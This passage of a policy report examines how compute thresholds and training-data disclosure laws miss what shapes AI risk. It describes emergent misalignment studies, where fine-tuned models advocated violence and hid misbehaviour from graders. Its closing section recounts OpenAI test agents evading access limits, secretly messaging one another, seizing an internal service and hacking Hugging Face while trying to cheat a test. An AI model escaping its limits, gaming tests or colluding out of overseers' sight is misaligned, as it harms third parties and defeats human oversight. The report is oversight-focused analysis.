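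All these models are tiny by current standards, too small even for the Commission's 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models. But filtering may work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. At that ratio, a filtered run of 10²⁶ operations would match an unfiltered one of about 1.4 × 10²² on medical text. Nobody has tested this near that scale, but it suggests that an official who judged a model by the size of its training run could badly overestimate its ability in one subject.

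Filtering doesn't reduce every kind of risk. Models that another team trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make behave badly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn from only a few documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. If they are right, "we filtered harmful content" could describe a strong safeguard or a weak one, depending on what kind of content was removed.

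### A small fine-tuning set

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a quick way to make money and advocated wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

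If each example was 500 tokens long, the whole set had about 3 million tokens. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, about five million times as many. A developer would report the same compute total with or without such a set.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI. They also generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct and incorrect answers to them. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct answers didn't. Because the questions were the same, both kinds of training must have used nearly the same amount of computation.

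They found the same effect in reinforcement learning with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. One automatic grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate ones. Models trained with the second grader became increasingly misaligned on unrelated questions. The tasks were again the same, and only the reward differed.

Insecure code in training data is harder to report than a biology filter, which a developer can describe in a sentence. The description "6,000 synthetic questions and answers about programming" fits secure and insecure code equally well. If the developer didn't know that the code was insecure, even a conscientious account of the data would omit the fact that mattered.

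Later work has confirmed the effect and made it seem less mysterious. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and tested them with about 3,200 questions, while most studies had used between eight and about fifty. When they trained models on good answers to the same prompts, almost no misalignment appeared. They also found that two models with the same overall rate of bad answers could misbehave quite differently, so a single published rate may not show the behaviour an official cares about.

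The strength of the effect depends on seemingly trivial details, such as the format of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing its content. This cut the misalignment rate by 52.5 per cent on average. They could also predict which questions would draw bad answers, based on how closely the original model associated those questions with the training data.

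A model may become misaligned without training on harmful text. *Position* (2026), a critique of this field, describes one model trained on odd tastes in art and another trained on toilet humour. About 6 per cent of the first model's coherent answers and 5 per cent of the second's counted as misaligned, compared with about 4 per cent in another team's test with insecure code. Either harmless oddities in the data can do real damage, or the usual eight-question test measures something other than malice. In either case, an inspector who searched the data for harmful passages would have found nothing to explain the scores.

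Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment now looks too optimistic. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similarly quick recovery in a different model, but it largely disappeared once they made the good and bad answers equally long. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models could pass the standard tests after further training on good examples and still misbehave when a question resembled the original bad data. A developer that declares that later training fixed a problem should therefore explain how it tested this.

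### Choices that a total doesn't reveal

Two developers who report the same number of operations may have made different decisions about:

- which text to collect and which to remove
- how much of the data other models should write, and for what purpose
- which tasks to set in reinforcement learning, and what to reward
- whether the graders see the model's reasoning or only its final answer
- the architecture, including how many of the parameters work on each token
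- how much safety training to give the model, and at what stage

A form can state the purpose of synthetic data accurately and still give an official the wrong idea of its effect. O'Brien and colleagues had a chatbot rewrite biology papers with deliberate errors, hoping that a model trained on them would learn false facts about hazardous biology. The model's score on a biology exam often went up instead, perhaps because the papers made it better at biology questions in general.

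Whether a grader scored a model's reasoning matters because developers read that reasoning for signs of trouble. After training that rewarded bad answers, o3-mini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" character. If the grader had also penalised remarks like that, the model might have learned to leave them out while behaving just as badly. Clean reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour if a grader has scored it, and an outsider can't tell from the reasoning alone whether one has.

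Earlier safety training can change the result too. When trained with the same rewards for bad answers, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. But safety training made no meaningful difference when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples. An official who knows that a developer did safety training therefore still can't predict how later training will affect the model.

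### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act requires two accounts of the training data. The first is a public summary, for which the Commission issued a template in July 2025. The provider names the main public datasets it used and lists the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content scraped (a smaller share for small companies). It also identifies the AI models that generated its synthetic data. The provider gives the size of the dataset as one of three bands, which for text are below 1 billion tokens, from 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion.

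The middle band is so wide that it is nearly useless for checking compute. Training a 70-billion-parameter model in that band could have taken anywhere from 4.2 × 10²⁰ to 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The template is more informative about data sources, since copyright holders were a large part of its intended audience.

The second account is the confidential technical file under Annex XI. It covers the origin and cleaning of the data, the number of data points, the main design choices, and what the provider designed the model to optimise. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice turns Annex XI into a documentation form, with room for a few hundred words on the training process. In the form's generic sample answer, the model first learns to predict the next word, then trains on human preferences. A provider could follow that sample without disclosing any reward or task. Companies that follow the code's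 safety chapter must also send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including a high-level description of its training method and data.

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems of any size that are available to the state's residents. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the act lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, the approximate size of the datasets, any cleaning and its purpose, and whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information.

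| Choice | EU public summary | EU technical file | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Main datasets and websites | Origin and method of selection | Sources or owners |
| Amount of data | Three bands | Number of data points | General range |
| Filtering | Illegal content and copyright | Methods | Whether, and for what purpose |
| Synthetic data | Models that generated it | As part of the data's origin | Whether the developer used it |
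| Tasks and rewards | No | In general terms | No |
| Whether graders see reasoning | No | Not specifically | No |
| Architecture | No | Yes | No |
| Safety training | Its data only | In general terms | Its data only |

If the models in *Deep Ignorance* had been large enough to require these reports, the public summaries for the filtered and unfiltered models could have been almost identical. Both models were trained on 550 billion tokens from the same public dataset, and the questions about illegal content wouldn't apply to biology papers, which are legal. The filter should appear in the technical file, and probably in the California document, because both rules cover data cleaning, but neither requires developers to report its effect.

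### What developers publish

Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 is unusually informative for one from a company of that size. It gives the number of training tokens and their approximate mixture: half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in languages other than English. From these figures, a reader can calculate that the model processed about 2.7 trillion tokens of code. But Meta describes its sources only as varied. The paper mentions filters for personal information and adult content, but doesn't give enough detail to calculate how much virology remained in the data.

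DeepSeek's paper on R1 is more useful on methods. In its first experiments, DeepSeek mainly rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. In a later stage, DeepSeek judged helpfulness from the final answer alone, but harmlessness from the whole response, including the reasoning. None of the laws requires developers to report this. DeepSeek didn't release the training problems, though, so outsiders can't tell what the model learned to do from the rewards.

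O'Brien and colleagues published nearly everything, including their models, code and training text. They withheld the documents they had filtered out, as a precaution.

Developers of biology models have sometimes specified what data they excluded from training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Officials could not infer these exclusions from the size of a training run, and once they know about them, they know what to test.

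Leading chatbot makers are vaguer. Several have mentioned filtering hazardous text, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method or with what result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) criticized model cards (similar to system cards) for often still omitting the amount of data removed and the computation used for filtering.

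The broadest survey is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 kinds of public information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies, with 20 items on data and nine on compute. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, and training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the big American developers scored in the middle.

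Part of the fall occurred because Wan and colleagues added companies and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, raised the standard for several items. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute (6 × 10²³ operations) in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

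The index came out before AB 2013 took effect and before the Commission could fine anyone, so the disclosures it measures were mostly voluntary. Companies that had signed the EU's code scored slightly higher than the rest, but mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The code alone will probably not lead companies to describe their data better.

### Trade secrets

Companies object that their data and methods are trade secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general over AB 2013 in December 2025. It argues that the law compels speech, takes its property without compensation and is too vague. CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it obtained from other people.

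On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), but he didn't make a final ruling on whether the law is valid. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

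California replied in July that the law regulates only commercial speech, because the disclosures help customers choose between products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). American courts generally give governments more freedom to require factual statements in commercial speech. CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule before the end of 2026. Developers have to comply unless a court blocks the law. In July, six months after the law took effect, CAIDP described Anthropic and OpenAI as "already working to comply".

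The objection is stronger for some kinds of information than others. A competitor could save months of experiments by copying a detailed data mixture or a reward design. It would gain very little from learning that a developer had removed hazardous virology from its training data and that the model then scored no better than chance on an exam. Secrecy is sometimes safer too, since a list of everything a biology filter removed would help someone who wanted to misuse it.

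Publishing ranges meets part of the objection, and both the EU and California allow it for dataset size. The ranges need to be narrow enough to be informative. A range of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, for example, would hide the exact figure but still let an official check a compute total to within a factor of two.

Confidential filing, as with the EU's technical file, gives companies more protection because competitors never see the document. The American states could accept descriptions of filters, rewards and graders on the same confidential terms as internal-use summaries, but the public would have to trust the officials who read them. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief in support of California, argues that the public itself needs to know how companies build these systems. This is a good reason to publish sources and test results, but a much weaker reason to publish reward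 designs.

Officials could also search the data on the developer's own machines, without taking a copy. This might work well for checking a biology filter, because an inspector could look for a sample of the papers that the developer says it removed. Emergent misalignment would be harder to check for. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced the effect to individual training examples and found that the most influential ones differed between model families and sizes. An inspector who had learned to recognise the dangerous examples for one model might therefore pick the wrong ones for the next. She would also need access to the model, to ask it both questions that resemble its training data and questions that don't.

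## Experiments and AI-run research between the large runs

A full description of the data and methods behind a training run can still cover only a small part of a developer's research. Before the run, the developer's staff test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models they never release. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, mostly in jobs too small to reach any compute threshold. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would have companies report on this research as well, and some would have them state how much computing they use for each purpose.

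### What OpenAI spent on experiments

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Inference cost another $1.8 billion, so the final runs made up about 7 per cent of OpenAI's computing spending.

The totals come from press reports of OpenAI's finances, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It added training and research together because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them. If OpenAI was spreading the research cost over three years, research and development would come to $6 billion instead of $5 billion, and the final runs would be about 8 per cent of it instead of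 10.

Epoch AI had no invoices for the final runs, so it estimated the cost of each. For GPT-4.5, which was probably the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $390 million. The top of all three gives about $1.2 billion, which would still be only a quarter of the research and development budget. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into a cost. Some of those estimates are very loose, such as the one for Sora Turbo, a video generator, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations.

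The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter of the year are projections. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Correcting these problems could change the 10 per cent figure quite a lot, but most of the money probably still went on something other than final runs.

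At $2 per H100-hour and 20 per cent utilisation, the remaining $4.5 billion would buy about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, or sixteen times the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. OpenAI could have used them for a dozen large runs that it abandoned, for many thousands of small experiments, or for a mixture of the two. An official could not determine which from the reports that current laws require.

A company's largest training runs can shrink while its research grows. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's projected spending on research and development computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An official who had only the reports on those two runs might have concluded that OpenAI was cutting back.

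### Evidence from other companies

When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, they disclosed what they had spent on research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with the estimated cost of each company's released models. Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with models released a quarter later, because a company pays for the research some months before the release.

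| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose cost is very uncertain. Without them, the central estimate falls to 12.2 per cent. Z.ai's spending figure covers only computing that it bought from other companies, so the true share could be lower. The article's assumed chip utilisation in reinforcement learning is 5 to 20 per cent in the main text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final runs.

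These are shares of spending, and final runs would make up a larger share of operations. Chips often sit idle during experiments because jobs fail or engineers are looking for errors, whereas companies take care to keep them busy during a final run. If final runs took 10 per cent of spending and used chips at 35 per cent utilisation, while the other research used them at 15 per cent, final runs would account for about a fifth of operations, which is still much less than the rest of the research.

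Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic says it extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. But if Denain and Wu are right, two developers could report final runs of the same size even though one had done several times as much research as the other.

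Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives a more recent but coarser breakdown for Anthropic. It combines figures from the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares with Tom's Hardware's own estimates. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, or 27 per cent. Training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent. A year earlier, their share was about half.

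Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes computing as a single resource that all the company's work shares. It doesn't divide the $5.93 billion any further, so that sum could include one enormous training run or none. The filing is preliminary, and the company may still change it.

### When AI systems do the research

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. A research agent might read earlier results, write the code for an experiment, start it on a few dozen chips and decide what to try next. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers in a similar time, five to seven days.

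The agent's own work is inference, which by itself triggers no compute threshold. The experiments it starts may involve training, but each can be small. In a year, the cluster of 100,000 H100s from earlier sections could run 1,200 experiments of 10²⁴ operations each, and none would reach even the European threshold of 10²⁵.

Inference can also use a lot of compute. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents all year, each writing 50 tokens a second with a model that has 200 billion active parameters. At 2 operations per parameter per token, running them would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, not counting the text they read or the experiments they start. That is nearly twice the European threshold, and a report on a training run would normally leave out all of it.

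The European Commission's exclusion for "lessons learnt by humans" may not cover AI-run research. If an agent designs the experiments, interprets them and changes the training code, the lessons have arguably been learnt by a machine. A provider would probably reply that the Commission meant to exclude exploratory research whoever does it. The compute more clearly counts if the company trains a new model on what its agents wrote, because compute used to generate private synthetic data is included.

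Researchers disagree about how much this work speeds up AI development. Anthropic's Mythos models rose above the company's earlier trend, but the Institute for Progress notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR's later finding of faster progress inside Anthropic covers only that company. The institute also thinks that full automation might only keep progress at its current rate. To decide between these possibilities, an official would want to know how much compute each company gives its research agents and whether more compute leads to faster progress.

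### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in February. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* defines "leads" as taking a task from a high-level prompt to a finished result, while a person mainly reviews and approves the work instead of guiding each step. Claude has some part in 90 per cent of the company's research and development, and about 30,000 agents work inside Anthropic at any time.

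Anthropic noted in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models made the ratings. If Claude really led 18 per cent of the work, and the models wrongly credited it with leading one in ten of the remaining tasks, the measured share would be 26 per cent. The very low figure for February is evidence against an error of that size, provided Anthropic used the same rating method throughout. But the models may make mistakes mainly on tasks that a person and Claude share, and such tasks have probably become more common. Outside researchers could check this by rating a random sample of tasks themselves. Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators access to its internal systems comparable to what its own risk teams have, which might make such a check possible.

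Even an accurate figure for the share of research work that Claude leads would not show how much compute that work uses. If Claude led 26 short tasks out of 100 and people led the 74 that needed large experiments, Claude's tasks might use 5 per cent of the research compute. They could also use more than 26 per cent, because agents can start many experiments without waiting for anyone. The share of work that Claude leads indicates how closely people direct the research, while the compute share indicates how much of the company's capacity the agents' work uses.

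OpenAI published a transparency report in the same week, but it described incidents and did not measure automation. Readers therefore couldn't compare the share of research done by AI systems at the two companies.

### Proposals for reporting compute by purpose

California has come closest to proposing a legal duty. Its November 2026 report on AI safety recommends that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. The Governor of California also lists transparency about automated research among the report's demands. Legislators would have to turn the recommendation into a bill before any company had to comply.

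A bill would need to define computing used "to automate AI development". Suppose an agent uses 10²² operations of inference to design an experiment, and the experiment uses 10²⁴. If the company reported only the agent's inference, its figure would be about a hundred times smaller than if it included the experiment. Including the experiment seems better, because readers would otherwise learn little from the figure about the resources that agents control. But the company would then have to decide whether to count an experiment that a person designed and an agent only started.

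In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with AI developers. Unlike a compute total, these disclosures could show which decisions people still make. They would be hard to compare between companies unless they also included some common figures.

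At the Institute for Progress, Fist and colleagues want similar information to be public but oppose a law that would compel its release. They recommend that companies voluntarily publish:

- the science of general AI progress
- how well AI can do specific research tasks
- how far the company has automated its research
- how it manages the risks, and any incidents
- the document that describes how its models should behave

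They would make disclosure mandatory only for risk management, incidents and the documents on model behaviour, and would add whistleblower protections. On the first two subjects, they argue that publishing the technical figures would reveal little to competitors, because leading companies in America and China probably know most of them already. They think the public interest in a company's own automation outweighs its commercial secrecy.

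That argument seems to support mandatory disclosure at least as well as voluntary disclosure. Some companies became less open between 2024 and 2025, when disclosure was mostly voluntary. A company that publishes also puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. Fist and colleagues have a better case for leaving detailed technical findings out of a mandate, since a few of those could help a foreign competitor. Reporting the total compute that agents use would reveal much less.

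Some researchers want to use the figures for a more demanding purpose, controlling the speed of AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress would do this through its proposed incentives for safer work, and here it counts serving customers as safer work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Since research agents also run on inference, such a rule would have to distinguish work for customers from work inside the company. Officials could not enforce either proposal without knowing what a company's chips were doing.

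### An account of every chip-hour

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Its method starts with all the computing a company uses and classifies it by purpose, so the same account covers large training runs and small experiments.

The company records every job in a database, with its chip-hours, chip type and time. The other fields depend on the kind of work.

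| Kind of work | Person or account | What the company records about the content | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | Customer's key or login | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | Internal key | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | Whether the output feeds into training, and research jobs it started |
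| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | The work it monitors |

The company leaves out transcripts where it has agreed not to keep the data.

The links matter most when agents do the research. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to improve a data filter. The agent trains 40 small models and starts two more agents, which train 100 models each. If each model takes 2 × 10²² operations to train, none reaches the lowest European threshold of 10²³. An auditor who follows the links can add up all 240 and see that the project used 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

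In the second step, the company converts its chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. It then uses AI systems and human reviewers to separate "capabilities" work from the rest. Capabilities work includes training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms, preparing data, and running the internal inference that supports these. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes models even partly more capable, including research that also improves safety. They admit that they can't define the category crisply, but they care less about exactly where the line falls than about ensuring that work outside it can't greatly improve capabilities.

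They illustrate the result with a company that uses its compute as follows:

| Purpose | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, without later training on the output | 19% |
| Serving customers, with later training on the output | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

These numbers are only an example, though the capabilities research share is close to the 66 per cent that Tom's Hardware estimates for training, research and internal use at Anthropic. In a second example, with pacing, capabilities research falls to 20 per cent and customers get 51 per cent.

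In the third step, the company would publish the shares, its methods, the rates it used to convert one chip into another, and an estimate of the remaining error, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities, choosing larger projects more often. If a tenth of the compute in that group were misclassified, the sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misclassified project, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

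The share of compute that goes to research can mislead without the total. OpenAI gave research and development a smaller share of its compute in 2025 than in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity more than quadrupled during 2025. If the share fell from about three-quarters to a half, the capacity available for research still roughly tripled. An official trying to judge the speed of research would need the number of H100-equivalent hours spent on it as well as the percentage.

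Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to financial statements or another document with serious penalties for misreporting. The move seems necessary because SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing every quarter. Dean and Larsen expect stronger liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully before signing them. That liability wouldn't help much if employees had misled the board, or if managers had arranged the work to look good under the definitions without lying.

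Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. This estimate is based on argument and assumes that the auditor has the extra measures and that they work. A trial at a working company could produce a quite different figure.

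If the 6 per cent is a share of all the computing a developer uses, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could have 60,000 of them in the wrong category. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform about 7.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough for seven runs at the American states' threshold. A company that reported 20 per cent for capabilities research might be using 26 per cent. Reports with that margin of error would be accurate enough to show that a company had cut its research from 66 per cent to about 20, but too rough to enforce a limit of exactly 20.

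### One job with three purposes

Even with a perfect log, an auditor can find it difficult to classify computing work that serves several purposes. Suppose a company simulates millions of customer conversations with a new version of its chatbot. It uses the conversations to train a monitoring model that recognises misuse, scores the chatbot's answers to decide whether the product is ready, and saves the best answers as training data for its next model.

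The whole job uses 5 per cent of the company's compute over two weeks: 3 points for generating the conversations, 1.5 for training the monitor and 0.5 for scoring the answers. Apart from this job, capabilities research uses 60 per cent, other research 4, misuse classifiers 3 and customers 21, and the remaining 7 per cent is idle. The published shares depend on which category the company counts the job in.

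| How the company classifies the job | Capabilities research | Other research | Misuse classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capabilities research | 65% | 4% | 3% |
| All safety research | 60% | 9% | 3% |
| All misuse monitoring | 60% | 4% | 8% |
| Divided by step | 63% | 6% | 3% |

Dean and Larsen's definition supports the first row, because the job produces data that will make the next model more capable. The last row counts the conversations as capabilities research and the monitor and scoring as other research. But the company could defend a different division. If engineers also use the scores to choose the next model's training settings, the scoring belongs under capabilities too. The company could also count most of the conversations as other research, because it would have needed them for the monitor even if it had saved none as training data.

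The choice of classification barely changes the impression that this company mostly does capabilities research. It changes the account of its safety work much more, since "other research" more than doubles from 4 to 9 per cent between the first two rows. It could also determine whether the company had broken a pacing rule. Suppose the law limited capabilities research to 20 per cent, and the company's other capabilities work took 17. Depending on how this job was classified, the total would be 22, 17 or exactly 20 per cent.

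The strict definition might discourage safety work. Under a limit, a company that improved its monitor with data it could also use elsewhere would lose some of its allowance for capabilities research. A definition based on the job's main purpose would avoid this, but a company could easily claim that the main purpose was safety, and the claim would be hard to disprove. Casper and colleagues and Erben and colleagues disagreed about a similar exemption for safety training in a single run, where the amounts of compute were tiny, but here they can be large. Scripps News reports that Anthropic devotes between 6 and 12 per cent of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task.

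If companies reported mixed work on a separate line, less would depend on how capabilities research is defined. The company in the example would report 60 per cent for capabilities research and 5 per cent for work with several purposes, so readers could see that the true figure for capabilities research lay between 60 and 65 per cent. A legislature could still count all mixed work against a limit, but it would be doing so openly.

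Some jobs will also change category after publication. If the company had saved the conversations only to test its monitor, it could honestly have reported the job as safety research. Three months later, another team might train a model on the same conversations. The record of datasets used in each research job would let an auditor trace the data back to the original job, and the company would then have to correct its earlier figures.

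## Internal use, safety incidents and company decisions

Even a complete record of a company's chip-hours would not show what its AI agents did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face announced a break-in four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

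### What happened and who knew

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The last column shows what an official could have learned from a hardware register or a training-run report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time | Register or run report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents tried to get round limits on their internet access and began leaving one another messages | Apparently nobody | The size of the run, at most |
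| Around 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI saw some of this | The size of the run, at most |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an evaluation in progress; on-call responders advised that it need not stop | Those responders | Nothing, because an evaluation is inference |
| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service; OpenAI took it offline, made fixes and resumed cyber evaluations | Incident responders, but the leaders in charge did not know about the messages | Nothing |
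| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The public, but not who was responsible | Nothing |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and published a statement | Everyone | Nothing |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the main model involved | OpenAI | A total that stopped growing, if anyone collected running totals |

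The public learned about the message board from an OpenAI talk at a security conference on 5 August, twelve weeks after the board began, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI also let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

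The attack took very little computing. Suppose all 1,200 agents wrote 50 tokens a second for five days, using a model with 200 billion active parameters. At 2 operations per parameter per token, they would have used about 10²² operations, a thousandth of the European threshold for a training run. The cluster of 100,000 H100s from earlier examples could perform that many in under five minutes at 40 per cent utilisation. Multiplying the total by a hundred, to allow for the text the agents read, would still give only a tenth of the threshold.

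The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part in the attack. At best, an official reading a run report would have seen another large model of a familiar size. OpenAI had trained the prototype during the weeks when agents could reach the message board and the internet. That access may have taught it to look for similar openings, but the run's operation count would have been the same if the agents had been unable to reach either one.

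The evidence is stronger for what the agents did than for what managers decided. Hugging Face's own records confirm part of the account, and Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and reasoning. But their review did not cover the incidents in May or OpenAI's own investigation, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The account of who knew what on 27 June, and why evaluations resumed on 7 July, still comes mostly from OpenAI. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

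### Decisions that no compute figure records

A report that gives the size of a training run has no place for any of these decisions:

- using a model inside the company before its release
- widening an agent's access to other systems
- overruling someone who objects on safety grounds
- pausing or resuming training
- shelving a finished model

OpenAI made several such decisions in the weeks around the attack. It used a model internally that it did not plan to sell, and it gave many agents shared credentials for the same software service, which it withdrew from new work after the July compromise. On 27 June its responders decided that an evaluation could continue. The evaluation would have used the same amount of computing whether or not a colleague had argued for stopping it, so a compute report would not show such a disagreement.

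A model that is never released can be entirely absent from the public record. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, finds that it ignores limits on its access, and decides not to release it. The American state laws require a transparency report only when a model is released, so the company never has to publish one. Its own staff could still use the model to write code or run experiments.

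On 25 July, OpenAI decided to pause the prototype and models derived from it, and it moved the prototype's weights to restricted storage. The company says it restarts such models one workload at a time, with limited network access and extra monitoring. The public learned these details from OpenAI's own technical report, which came out a month after the pause began.

An official who received a running compute total every week would have seen the prototype's total stop growing. The total would also have stopped growing if the data centre had lost power, or if OpenAI had moved the chips to a more promising model. The official could have learned the reason only if the company explained it or let her see its internal records.

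### Summaries and incident reports under SB 53

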